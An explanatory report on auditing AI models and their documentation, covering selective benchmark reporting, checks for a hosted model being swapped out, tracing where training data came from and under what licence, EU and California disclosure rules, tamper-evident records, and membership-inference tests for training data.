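A document can mislead readers by omission even if every statement in it is true. Companies have a commercial reason to publish tests of what their models can do, but publishing tests of risks may expose them to lawsuits. The 2024 edition of the Index found that 12 of 14 companies described the risks of their models, but only 5 disclosed evaluations of unintentional harm and 4 of intentional harm. A reader who sees a long list of risks could easily assume that someone had measured them.

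A company may leave information out for reasons other than bad faith. Google declined to publish how much computation it used for training because competitors could combine that figure with others to work out its methods. Other companies worried about legal exposure over their data, and some did not have the information. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* also reports that some companies said they told their customers more than the public. The bank may therefore be able to get an answer in confidence that a researcher could not.

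Documents can also arrive late or go out of date. Stanford HAI reports that Google was significantly late in releasing the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, which drew criticism from British lawmakers. Until they were released, customers had the model without its main documents. A card goes out of date when a company replaces the model and leaves the old card in place. The Index's scores also go out of date, since they describe companies' flagship models from 2025.

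Selective results are harder to notice because each published figure is genuine. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 90%, and engineers test it on five separate sets of 2,000 questions. Chance typically moves each score by about 0.7 percentage points, so the best of the five will be about 0.8 points too high on average. Leaving out a difficult topic can inflate the score much more. If the 300 overdraft questions had stayed in the English test and the model had answered a third of them correctly, its score would have been 83% instead of 91%. A reviewer should ask for a list of every test the company ran, including those it chose not to publish.

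If nobody can repeat a test, readers have to take the company's word for the result. Details that seem minor, such as the wording of the instructions or the rule for marking answers, can change a score considerably. Two companies could therefore report different scores for equally capable models, and readers could not tell why.

### Checking documents against the running model

The most direct check on a reported score is to run the test again. The tester needs the same version of the model, the same questions, instructions and settings, and the same marking rule. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an honest rerun will rarely produce exactly the same score. If the model answers a proportion *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the score, is at most about

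√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

A score of 91% on 2,000 questions has a standard error of 0.64 percentage points, and the difference between two such runs has a standard error of about 0.9. If the rerun gave 90%, the tester would have no reason to doubt the card. A score of 84% would need an explanation other than chance. The company might have misreported the result, but the tester might also have used a different version or marked the answers more strictly, so it makes sense to vary the version and the marking one at a time before accusing the company.

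Even when a rerun exactly matches the reported score, both scores may be inflated because the questions were in the training data. To check, the tester can write new questions of the same kind and compare the scores. If the model scores 91% on the old questions and 78% on the new ones, it has probably memorised some of the old ones, unless the new ones are harder.

All of this assumes that the tester is running the documented model. When a company distributes its model as a file, the tester can confirm this by calculating a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents, and comparing it with the one in the documents. Changing even one parameter would produce a different hash. The *Model Documentation Form* gives a secure hash as an example of evidence in this case. For a model offered as an online service, its example is the service's web address. The address shows where the bank sends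 its questions, but not which parameters produce the answers. The company could save money by running a smaller model at the same address, or a compressed copy that stores each parameter less precisely (quantisation).

A tester can look for such a substitution by comparing the service's behaviour with that of a trusted copy of the documented model. The copy might come from published weights or from a computer that the company operates under the assessor's supervision. The tester sends the same question many times to both. Suppose the trusted copy answers "yes" 350 times out of 500 (70%) and the service 300 times (60%). The standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so if the models were identical, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in a thousand comparisons. With 50 answers from each, the standard error would be more than 9 points, and the same gap would be very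 weak evidence of a substitution.

For longer answers, the tester needs a measure of how similar two texts are, such as the proportion of words they share. If the models are the same, an answer from the service should resemble the trusted copy's answers about as closely as those answers resemble one another. The tester calculates the difference between the average similarity within each group and the average similarity between the groups. The tester then randomly shuffles the labels "trusted" and "service" among the answers to each question and recalculates the difference, repeating this *m* times. If *k* of the shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the real one, the probability of seeing such a difference by chance is about (*k* + 1)/(*m* + 1). If 4 out of 999 shuffles do, the probability is 0.005, which is strong evidence that the service and the trusted copy behave differently.

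A test that finds a difference does not show its cause, because the service might be using the documented parameters with different settings or hidden standing instructions. The tester should therefore connect directly to the model company's service rather than through the bank's app, where the bank's instructions and filter affect the answers. A test that finds no difference is also inconclusive, because a small sample can miss a slight change. A company that recognised the test questions could also send them to the documented model and everything else to a cheaper one, so it is better to use questions like those ordinary customers ask.

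Only 5 of the 13 companies in the 2025 Index had released the weights of their flagship model. An outsider has no trusted copy of the other eight models to compare with. The bank could still save the model's answers to a set of questions on the day of the review and send the same questions again every month. That would probably reveal a substantial change to the model, but it could not show whether the model matched its card on the day of the review.

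## Recording where training data came from

Whether the model company obtained its training data lawfully depends on what it did in the past, so the evidence has to come from records. Few outsiders see these records, and Wan and colleagues found that training data is among the topics on which companies are most opaque. An assessor who gets access has to trace the data from its source to the training run, because the record at each step is only as reliable as the earlier records it builds on.

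### One article's route into a model

A model company might use a crawler, a program that visits web pages and copies them, to collect an article about overdraft fees that a personal-finance website published in 2023. The crawl log should include the page's address, the time of the visit, the crawler's name, a hash of the page and the site's robots.txt file, in which the owner states which crawlers may visit. These records show what the company took and whether the owner had objected by then. The company can't trace the text to its source if it keeps the text but deletes the log, or if it downloads somebody else's bulk copy of the web without noting which edition.

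The company also needs a right to use the article. The clearest record is a signed licence that names the works and covers training. A genuine licence may not cover training if, for example, it only grants the right to show the article to readers. Without a licence for training, the company needs a legal argument and facts to support it. EU law allows text and data mining unless the rights holder has opted out, so the company must be able to show that it looked for an opt-out when it collected the page. American companies tend to rely on fair use, which courts decide case by case. If the article quotes a named customer, data protection law matters too. Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026) reports that European regulators opened a consultation in July 2026 on draft guidelines for web scraping in generative AI.

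Next, software filters out pages that are too short, in the wrong language or full of advertising. The record for this step is the version of the filtering code, its settings and the number of pages each rule removed. This record shows that the article got through, and in what form. Filters often strip the text at the foot of a page, where the author's name and the copyright notice tend to be.

Deduplication can do more damage. If three other sites have copied the article, the software keeps one version and discards the rest. If the version it keeps comes from a site that marks everything as free to reuse, the records will give the article the wrong owner and licence. A log of each group of duplicates, including the addresses of the discarded copies, would preserve the real origin.

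Developers decide how often each source appears in training. They might repeat finance articles four times and use only a tenth of the forum posts. A manifest should list every file with its hash and its share of the training mixture. This establishes what data was available for training, but the manifest becomes inaccurate if engineers change the mixture partway through and nobody updates the record.

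Finally, the training log should connect the manifest to one model. It should record the manifest's hash, the version of the training code, the order in which the model processed the data, and the hashes of the checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved during training) and of the final parameters. If a run crashes and the engineers resume from an older checkpoint with newer data, a log of the second run alone will be incomplete.

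A reviewer should trace a sample of documents in the final dataset back to their sources to find text that the company had no right to use. They should also trace a sample of signed licences forward to the dataset to find licensed works that the manifest attributes to another source.

How a developer acquired its training data can decide a lawsuit. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which a US federal court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement, which was approved in July 2026.

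### Relabelled licences

Pirated books can be distributed under a licence that looks valid. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from the pirate library Bibliotik, circulated under the MIT licence, which allows almost any reuse, but nobody who distributed it had the right to grant that licence. A Danish rights group forced the dataset's withdrawal in 2023, after several companies had trained models on it.

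In the same year, a group of machine-learning researchers and lawyers called the Data Provenance Initiative measured how reliable dataset licences were in general. Their paper, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), audited 44 popular collections of text for fine-tuning, containing 1,858 datasets. For each dataset, annotators gathered every licence reported in the accompanying papers and on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, three sites where researchers share code and data. They looked for a licence that the dataset's authors had given specifically to the data, and sorted it by permitted use. If a dataset had several, they applied the strictest.

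The three sites listed no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. The annotators reduced this to 31%, so in most of these cases a licence existed but the site did not show it.

The paper's abstract puts the error rates above 50%, and its introduction states that 66% of the Hugging Face licences it analysed were in the wrong category, but most of those errors are missing labels. Hugging Face listed 462 of the datasets as open to commercial use. The annotators agreed about 176 of them, found no licence for 164, and found that the other 122 allowed only non-commercial or academic use. A company that relied on the label would therefore have broken the dataset creators' terms about a quarter of the time. Some of the 122 are debatable, because the audit treated OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its outputs to build competing models, as a non-commercial licence.

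Contributors had often mistaken the licence on a project's code for the licence on its data, which is easy to correct. But the audit took the dataset authors' word that they had rights in the data, so it would not necessarily have caught a more serious problem, such as another dataset like Books3.

Later audits have covered more material and traced it further along the supply chain. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) collected metadata for 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked whether datasets and models labelled with permissive licences included the documents that those licences require. Of the datasets, 96.5% lacked the full licence text and only 2.3% had both the text and a copyright notice. Among models trained on datasets that had both, only 27.59% kept the notice. Jewitt and colleagues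 warn that reuse without these documents may fall outside the licence. That legal risk is real, but probably smaller than the risk of relying on a licence from somebody who had no right to grant it, since an author who chooses the label "MIT" has made the intention to permit reuse fairly clear.

*Don't Trust the Label* (July 2026) is closer to the Books3 problem. It traces 232,270 chains, each from a dataset through a model to an application, and finds that 62.3% include at least one item with no declared licence. Share-alike terms, which require derived works to carry the same terms, applied to the dataset in 15,678 chains and were kept through to the application in 739 of them (4.7%). Permissive licences were kept in 95.1%, though no doubt partly because developers choose permissive licences for their own software anyway.

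These are percentages of chains, and a popular dataset appears in thousands of them. A tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model with a licence came after a dataset without one in a chain, so correcting the records of a few popular datasets would help a great deal. A changed label does not prove a breach, because the study compared labels without determining anyone's legal rights. The larger problem is that only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets, and nobody can trace a chain for the rest.

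### Compilations, synthetic data and base models

A dataset made from other datasets can pass on only the rights that came with its parts. The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which 1,656 applications on GitHub use, has the permissive Apache-2.0 licence. Its developers declared 21 training datasets, of which nine have no declared licence and three have share-alike terms. A reviewer who checked only the model's licence would miss this. A compilation can also contain terms that are impossible to satisfy together, for example when two parts require the whole to carry different licences.

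Synthetic data, meaning text or images that another model produced, needs a different record, one that names the generating model and its version and includes the prompts and the terms of use in force at the time. Mahari and colleagues point to WizardCoder, a programming model whose developers licensed it for commercial use although they had trained it on OpenAI outputs not available for that purpose. The generating model had its own training data, so the trail continues into another company's records and usually ends there. Some synthetic text has no record because people post it on websites and crawlers collect it as if a person had written it.

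The same difficulty affects anyone who builds on a base model. If the bank fine-tuned the model company's model on old customer chats, it could document every chat and its customers' consent, but it would still know nothing about the much larger amount of text the model company had used first.

### The EU's summary of training content

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Unlike some of the Act's other duties, this one also applies to open-source models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form, which requires more detail about some sources than others.

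| Source | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | A name and link for each large one, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are already public knowledge, otherwise a general description |
| Scraped websites | The crawlers' names, purposes, behaviour and dates, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
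| Users' data | Whether the provider used it, and which services it came from |
| Synthetic data | The models that produced it, or a description if they are not on the market |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. Smaller companies can list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The provider reports the total amount of text by ticking one of three boxes, and the middle box covers 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

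The publisher of the overdraft article could find out from a complete summary whether its website was among the most heavily scraped, but not whether the article was in the data. If the website is not listed, the Commission recommends that the provider answer a request about it, but the provider may refuse.

A company that modifies another provider's model has to summarise only the data it added and name the original model. The duty to publish a summary began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. They may also leave gaps if they explain why the information is unavailable. Until the later deadline, a compliant summary can therefore refer readers to a base model that has no summary.

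The AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It checks whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but not whether particular works were in the data. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August.

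Compliance was slow to start. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, devised 242 measures of a summary's quality but had found only five summaries to assess by 12 January 2026. In August, the same Dublin research group, the AI Accountability Lab, assessed 39 summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) and found that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template explicitly asks for them. Most providers mentioned Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web that a non-profit updates regularly, but did not give the edition, so the publisher of the overdraft article could not check whether that edition contained the article.

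As of December 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries the group had found and 46 models that it believed should have one but did not. The group gave one summary from Pleias, a small developer, A+ for both transparency and usefulness. It gave OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Microsoft's for Phi-4 D and F. A provider could reasonably dispute some of the 46, since closely related models can share a summary. Providers have less excuse for omitting the lists of websites, because the template leaves little room for interpretation on that point.

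### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013, which has applied since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of the datasets they used, including the sources, the approximate number of data points, when the data was collected, and whether it was licensed, synthetic, personal or subject to copyright. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bill was weakened as it passed through the legislature. "A description" of the data became "a high-level summary", general ranges replaced exact counts, and the final text had no enforcement provisions. The law has no equivalent of the EU's list of domains.

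Companies have interpreted the requirement loosely. Shen and colleagues found that OpenAI posted a short document with general descriptions such as "publicly available data". Google posted one brief statement for all of its generative services, from Search to YouTube, in which it acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted and personal material. Anthropic's document was the most detailed of the three, but none was specific enough to protect anybody's copyright or personal data. The comparison covers too few companies to give a compliance rate.

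xAI sued to stop the law, arguing that it forces companies to speak and to give away trade secrets. A federal district court refused to block enforcement while the case continues, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that California asked the appeals court to uphold that decision. The appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a ruling by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The law therefore remains in force. One of xAI's complaints is that the law does not make clear how the information would help consumers. Shen and colleagues, who want more transparency, make nearly the same criticism.

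### Inspecting the data itself

Even a full and honest account of how somebody built a dataset may not reveal what is in it. LAION-5B, published in 2022 by the German non-profit LAION, is a list of about 5.85 billion links to images on the web, with their captions. LAION explained how it had selected the entries from Common Crawl and let anyone download the list. Developers used parts of it to train well-known image generators. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse.

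Thiel could not check the images by downloading them, because possessing child abuse material is a crime. LAION had published a score for each entry that estimated how likely it was to be unsafe, and Thiel used the scores to make a shortlist. Thiel then submitted the links to PhotoDNA, a service that uses a perceptual hash to compare images with known abuse material. Unlike an ordinary hash, a perceptual hash changes little when somebody resizes or slightly alters a picture. Thiel also searched for entries that resembled the matches, and child-protection specialists verified many of the results.

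The search found 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008 by the time of the report. The true number was probably higher, because many links no longer worked and matching against a database of known images cannot detect new ones. LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version in August 2024 with 2,236 links removed, but this did not change the models that developers had already trained on the original.

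Random sampling would almost certainly have missed the problem. With 3,226 such entries among 5.85 billion, an inspector would have to check about 5.4 million at random to have a 95% chance of finding one. Inspectors therefore need to know what to look for and have a tool that can find it. This makes the EU template's question about removing illegal content more important than it might seem. For the same reason, it is worrying that AI Accountability Lab found no mention of child abuse material in the relevant part of xAI's summary for Grok.

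Text is easier to search, and a US court has allowed authors to inspect OpenAI's training data for their work. But Shen and colleagues note that an inspector who searches for identical passages might miss translations, paraphrases or copies with typing errors. With a list of links, an inspector may also see a different image from the one the model was trained on, because a website's owner can replace the image behind a link.

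Most rights holders can only infer from the finished model whether it was trained on their documents. It may help to plant invisible characters in the documents beforehand, as Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) did for fine-tuning in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*.

### Making records hard to alter

A company under investigation could rewrite its manifest or leave out an embarrassing dataset. Shen and colleagues distinguish between checking whether a company used the data it disclosed and checking whether it disclosed all the data it used. The second check is much harder because an assessor does not know what to look for. Several techniques can help, though some take far more resources than others.

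**Hashing** requires the fewest resources. The company computes a hash of each document, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one short code represents the entire dataset. This structure is called a Merkle tree. If the company deposits the final code with a third party before training, it cannot later change a document without producing a different code. It can also prove that one document belongs to the dataset without revealing the others. For a billion documents, the proof needs about 30 hashes, or roughly 1 kilobyte. The work depends on the amount of data, so the method suits a model of any size. A matching code proves only that the dataset has not changed since the deposit.

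With a **digital signature**, the signer uses a secret key to produce a code from the record, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed and that the record has not changed. A publisher could sign a licence together with the hashes of the articles it covers, and an independent service could add the date. Signing takes a fraction of a second, regardless of the model's size. But people can sign false statements, so a signature is most useful when the signer has no reason to help the model company.

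**Trusted hardware** can connect the dataset to the training run. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The processor then signs a statement that includes a hash of the program. If the program also hashes the data as it reads it, the statement can cover the data and the resulting parameters. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), Zhu, Yin and colleagues found that this protection slowed most language-model queries by only a few per cent, for models of up to 70 billion parameters. Those tests involved running models, and protection is likely to slow the training of a large model more because it must also cover the data that many chips constantly exchange. The assessor also has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

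**Retraining checks** need no special hardware. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed that developers save checkpoints during training, along with the data order and settings. A verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the checkpoints divide training into 100 segments and the verifier repeats five at random, the check takes about 5% of the computation used in the original training. The five have an 84% chance of including at least one affected segment if the developer used undeclared data in 30 segments, but only a 5% chance if it did so in one. Storage is also expensive, because a checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model takes up most of a terabyte once it includes everything needed to resume training.

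The original experiments used small image classifiers. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud extended the idea to language models in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), using a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Repeating a training run rarely gives identical numbers, because chips can add the same figures in a different order, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022), Zhang, Liu and colleagues used that tolerance to construct false records that passed the original check. The verifier also needs access to the data, which a company may refuse to give.

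**Zero-knowledge proofs** avoid that objection. They let a company prove that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers used. For training, the company commits to the dataset with a hash and specifies the starting parameters and the training procedure. The proof shows that this procedure and dataset produce the final parameters. Unlike a sampled retraining check, it covers every step, so the company cannot add extra data unnoticed.

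Zero-knowledge proofs of training require a lot of computation. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. At that speed, 10,000 steps would take more than three months. Today's leading language models are thousands of times larger than that classifier.

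Fine-tuning is more manageable. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, prove the steps of LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. They report 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, so 1,000 steps would take between five and nine hours if the company proved them one after another. The final proof is 4 to 6 megabytes, and anyone can check it in under 200 milliseconds. The training has to use simplified arithmetic, which made the model slightly worse at predicting text. The proof also doesn't cover how the base model was made, so if the bank used this method for its customer chats, it could prove only what it had added to the model company's model.

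Even a proof that covered the base model would not establish that the company had obtained the data lawfully. Akgül and colleagues include licences in the manifest that their proof covers, so a company could prove that it had followed a rule such as "use only permissively licensed data". But the proof would not check whether the licence labels were correct. If the manifest listed Books3, which contains pirated books, under its MIT label, the hashes would match, the signatures could be genuine and the proof would still be valid.

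## Testing a model for traces of its training data

The publisher of the overdraft article cannot read the model company's crawl logs or manifest, but it may be able to query the finished model. Membership inference, which estimates from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data, was first studied as a privacy risk. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) tested it on classifiers, including one trained on hospital discharge records, where finding a person's record in the training data would reveal that they had been a patient. Rights holders now want to use the method as evidence against AI companies, which requires a much lower rate of false accusations.

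### Why training leaves a trace

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. During training, software compares those probabilities with the token that actually comes next and adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable. Training on the overdraft article therefore makes its wording slightly more probable than it would otherwise have been. A tester can measure this with the average log-likelihood of a document *d* under a model *M*:

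*L*_M(*d*) = (1/*T*) × Σ log *p*_M(token *t* | the tokens before it),

where *T* is the number of tokens in the document and the sum runs over all of them. The closer the result is to zero, the better the model predicts the document.

This number alone is weak evidence, because some texts are easier to predict than others. "Please do not share your PIN with anyone" would score well in almost any model, and a table of sort codes would probably score badly even if it had been in the training data. Testers can remove much of this difference with a reference model whose training data did not include the document. The reference-based score is

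score(*d*) = *L*_target(*d*) − *L*_reference(*d*).

The ideal reference model would be a copy of the target model trained on everything except the document. Nobody outside the company has one, so testers use an earlier version of the model or a similar model from another developer instead. They also need the probabilities of individual tokens, which many commercial services do not provide.

### Measuring how well a test works

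Researchers call a document that was in the training data a member and any other document a non-member. The most common measure of a membership test is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

To claim that a particular text was in the training data, a tester needs a threshold score as well as a ranking. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that score above the threshold, and the true-positive rate is the share of members that do. Researchers often set the threshold so that the false-positive rate is 1% and then report the true-positive rate. A test can have a fairly good AUC and still identify very few members at that threshold.

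To calculate either measure, researchers need to know whether each test document was in the model's training data. For years most of them guessed, for example by assuming that old Wikipedia articles were in it and new ones were not.

### The OLMo 2 experiment

In October 2026, a team in Stockholm avoided having to guess what a model was trained on by repeating part of a real model's training. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo 2 models and the order in which they processed it. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, was trained on 4 trillion tokens and then on another 50 billion in a final stage. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) started from the institute's saved copy of this model before the final stage. They repeated that stage with the same data in the same order, but replaced 0.135% of the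 tokens with documents of their own.

The documents came in 7,814 pairs, mostly of scientific papers from arXiv, Wikipedia pages or posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The team matched the two documents in each pair by source, length and how well the starting model predicted them, then chose one at random to include in the training data. The institute's own run served as the reference because its data was otherwise identical.

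The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the chosen document appeared once and the team found no passage of 40 or more words from either document in the model's earlier training data. Training on a document raised its average log-likelihood by 0.0221 more than its partner's, which makes each token about 2% more probable on average. The trained document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, so the effect is real.

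The average effect of training on a document was still too small to identify individual documents reliably. The AUC was 0.767, but at a 1% false-positive rate the test identified only 3.8% of the training documents. The scores of held-out documents had a standard deviation of 0.0286, which was larger than the average effect, so a threshold high enough to exclude 99% of them also excluded nearly all the training documents.

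A collection of documents gives much stronger evidence, because random variation tends to cancel out when the tester averages over many pairs. If *e* is the average difference within pairs divided by its standard deviation, a test that wrongly detects training 5% of the time and correctly detects it 80% of the time (80% power) needs about

*n* = ((1.645 + 0.842) / *e*)²

pairs. In the experiment *e* was 0.71, which gives 13 pairs. The result depends heavily on the reference model:

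| Reference model | AUC | Members caught at a 1% false-positive rate | Pairs needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The near-identical run | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |
| A run with the same data in a different order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| The model before its final stage | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
| None (average log-likelihood alone) | 0.519 | 1.4% | Not reported |

An outsider's situation will most likely resemble the third or fourth row. A better score can help somewhat. When the team divided each document's score by an estimate of its random error, the first row's 3.8% rose to 8.8%. Setting a separate threshold for each type of document helped more with short, formulaic texts. With separate thresholds and the original score, the test caught 52% of StackExchange posts but only 5.5% of arXiv papers.

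Repetition made documents easier to detect. At a 1% false-positive rate, the test caught 6% of arXiv papers that appeared once in the training data, 14% of those that appeared twice, 41% of those that appeared four times and 79% of those that appeared eight times. These figures are rough because each group with repeated copies had only about 100 pairs. Later training made documents harder to detect. Those inserted near the beginning of the stage had lost about four-fifths of their peak effect by its end. The team then put both models through the institute's post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems. Afterwards, 89% of the average effect remained, although the AUC fell to 0.697.

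The experiment covers one model, far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and only its last stage of training. A document from the first 4 trillion tokens might leave a fainter trace, because much more training follows it. The inserted documents also began at the start of the model's input window, which may have made them easier to detect. The team planned the basic reference-based score in advance but added the collection-level tests and several other analyses later.

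Single texts are also hard to detect in somewhat larger models. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, counted exact copies of sentences from famous novels in the published training data of two model families. Without a reference model, a test on a 1-billion-parameter model had an AUC of about 0.6 for sentences with 1 to 999 copies. The AUC reached 0.83 only for famous lines, which had a median of about 1,200 copies. When Nik Khah compared models from the two families on the same sentences, differences in the number of copies explained less than 1% of the variation, and the effect showed no sign of being stronger at 13 billion parameters than at 7 billion. The OLMo 2 experiment had a 79% detection rate for eight copies, but it used whole papers and a near-identical reference, whereas Nik Khah used sentences of 10 to 16 words and had no such reference.

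### What a flag is worth

Suppose the publisher tests 1,000 of its articles, and the test catches 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. If the model company trained on 10% of the articles, the test will flag about 4 of the 100 members and 9 of the 900 non-members. If *π* is the proportion of members, the share of flags that are correct is

(*π* × 0.038) / (*π* × 0.038 + (1 − *π*) × 0.01).

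If the company trained on 10% of the articles, about 30% of the flags would be correct (0.0038 / 0.0128), so most of the publisher's accusations would be false. If it trained on half the articles, the test would flag about 19 members and 5 non-members, and 79% of the flags would be correct. At 0.2%, which is close to the share of the training stream that the OLMo 2 team replaced, fewer than 1 flag in 100 would be correct.

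The publisher does not know the proportion of members, because that is what it is trying to find out. Without evidence about that proportion, it cannot tell how many of the flags are correct, even if the false-positive rate is only 1%. Such evidence might come from a training summary that lists the publisher's website.

A publisher that wants a list of articles a model appears to have been trained on can limit the expected share of false accusations. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) compares each document's score with the scores of known non-members, then applies a standard correction for testing many documents at once. The correction shortens the list. When Banaei and colleagues applied it with a limit of 5%, in pools where half the documents were members, the basic score identified none of the 4,832 members and the improved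 one identified 54 on average.

### Testing a whole collection

Rights holders usually care about a body of work, such as all of a newspaper's articles, so a test of the whole collection often fits the dispute better than a test of a single text. Dataset inference is a test of this kind. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes a version for language models, in which an author supplies published texts and unpublished ones of the same kind, such as drafts.

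The tester divides both groups in half and calculates several membership scores for each text, because different scores work best for different kinds of writing. One score might use the average log-likelihood, and another might use only the least probable tokens. The tester uses the first halves to fit a formula that combines the scores to separate published from unpublished texts. The tester then applies the formula to the second halves and uses a *t*-test to check whether the difference between the groups is larger than chance would explain.

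Maini and colleagues tried this method on models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text with official training and validation portions. With about 1,000 passages per test, the method detected the training data in every part of the Pile they examined and produced no false positives, though the significance level was a fairly lenient 10%.

Results are worse in less controlled conditions. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) applied dataset inference and two related methods to the questions used to test AI models. This use is important because developers seldom disclose how far their training data overlaps with such tests. Only 201 of 335 results were correct. Dataset inference was right in 28 of 32 cases when the comparison texts came from the same source as the suspected ones and were certainly absent from training. All four errors were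 failures to detect real training data. The method was much less reliable when the comparison texts differed from the suspected ones.

### Unsuitable comparison texts

A test can detect any difference between two groups of texts, including differences unrelated to training. Maini and colleagues showed this with a popular test that had an AUC of about 0.7 at separating Wikipedia articles from before and after a model's training. They replaced the older articles with others from the same period that the model's developers had held out. Neither group was now in the training data, but the AUC was still about 0.7, so the test had detected the age of the articles.

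*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* reports that, on eight published sets of members and non-members, classifiers that never used the model outperformed the best membership tests. A high AUC on such a set is therefore not evidence that a test detects training.

Replacing one word of a sentence with a synonym does not produce a well-matched non-member. Nik Khah found that models gave the original a higher probability in over 90% of such pairs, but the gap was about the same whether the original appeared in the training data once or 100 times. The models assigned more probability to the author's choice of word, which usually fits its sentence better than a substitute. In a separate comparison with the same members and model, using newly written prose instead of these edited sentences raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.94.

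Using more documents does not fix an unfair comparison. In the OLMo 2 experiment, adding arXiv papers to the training data also made other arXiv papers more probable, by about 0.042 on average, which is nearly twice the extra effect of training on a particular paper. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers that were never in the training data with StackExchange posts, the collection-level test wrongly detected training more than 99.9% of the time.

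*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that the difficulty is fundamental. To know the false-positive rate for a commercial model, a tester would have to know how the same model would behave if its training data had not included the disputed text. Outsiders cannot retrain the model to find out, and other texts are an uncertain substitute. The paper also objects to using unpublished drafts for comparison in dataset inference. Other websites may quote or discuss a published article but not its unpublished drafts, so a model could learn some of the article's phrases without having the article itself in its training data.

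The OLMo 2 experiment partly addresses this objection because it used coin flips to make members and non-members comparable. It shows that collection-level tests can work when the two groups are comparable. A publisher whose articles are already online cannot create those conditions afterwards, so it would have to argue that its comparison texts are similar enough to its articles.

### Near-duplicates

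Even with suitable comparison texts, a test may detect a near-duplicate of the disputed document. If deduplication discarded the publisher's version of the overdraft article and kept a copy from another site, the publisher's version would be a non-member, but the model would still have trained on almost the same text.

In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated the two possibilities by training models on data that included the exact document, its near-duplicates, both or neither. A standard test compares only the models trained without near-duplicates, so its threshold doesn't account for them.

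The team tried this with 200 groups of similar news articles and a 2.8-billion-parameter model. When a document was absent from the training data but its near-duplicates were present, the test wrongly flagged it 99.7% of the time, despite a nominal false-positive rate of 1%. A flag multiplied the odds that a document was in the training data by about 62 when there were no near-duplicates but by only about 1 when there were, so in the second case it was worthless as evidence about the exact document. Removing very similar articles and retraining did not solve the problem, because the less similar ones that remained still caused false flags. These results come from fine-tuning, which tends to leave stronger traces than a model's main training, so the rate of false flags for the bank's model could be quite different.

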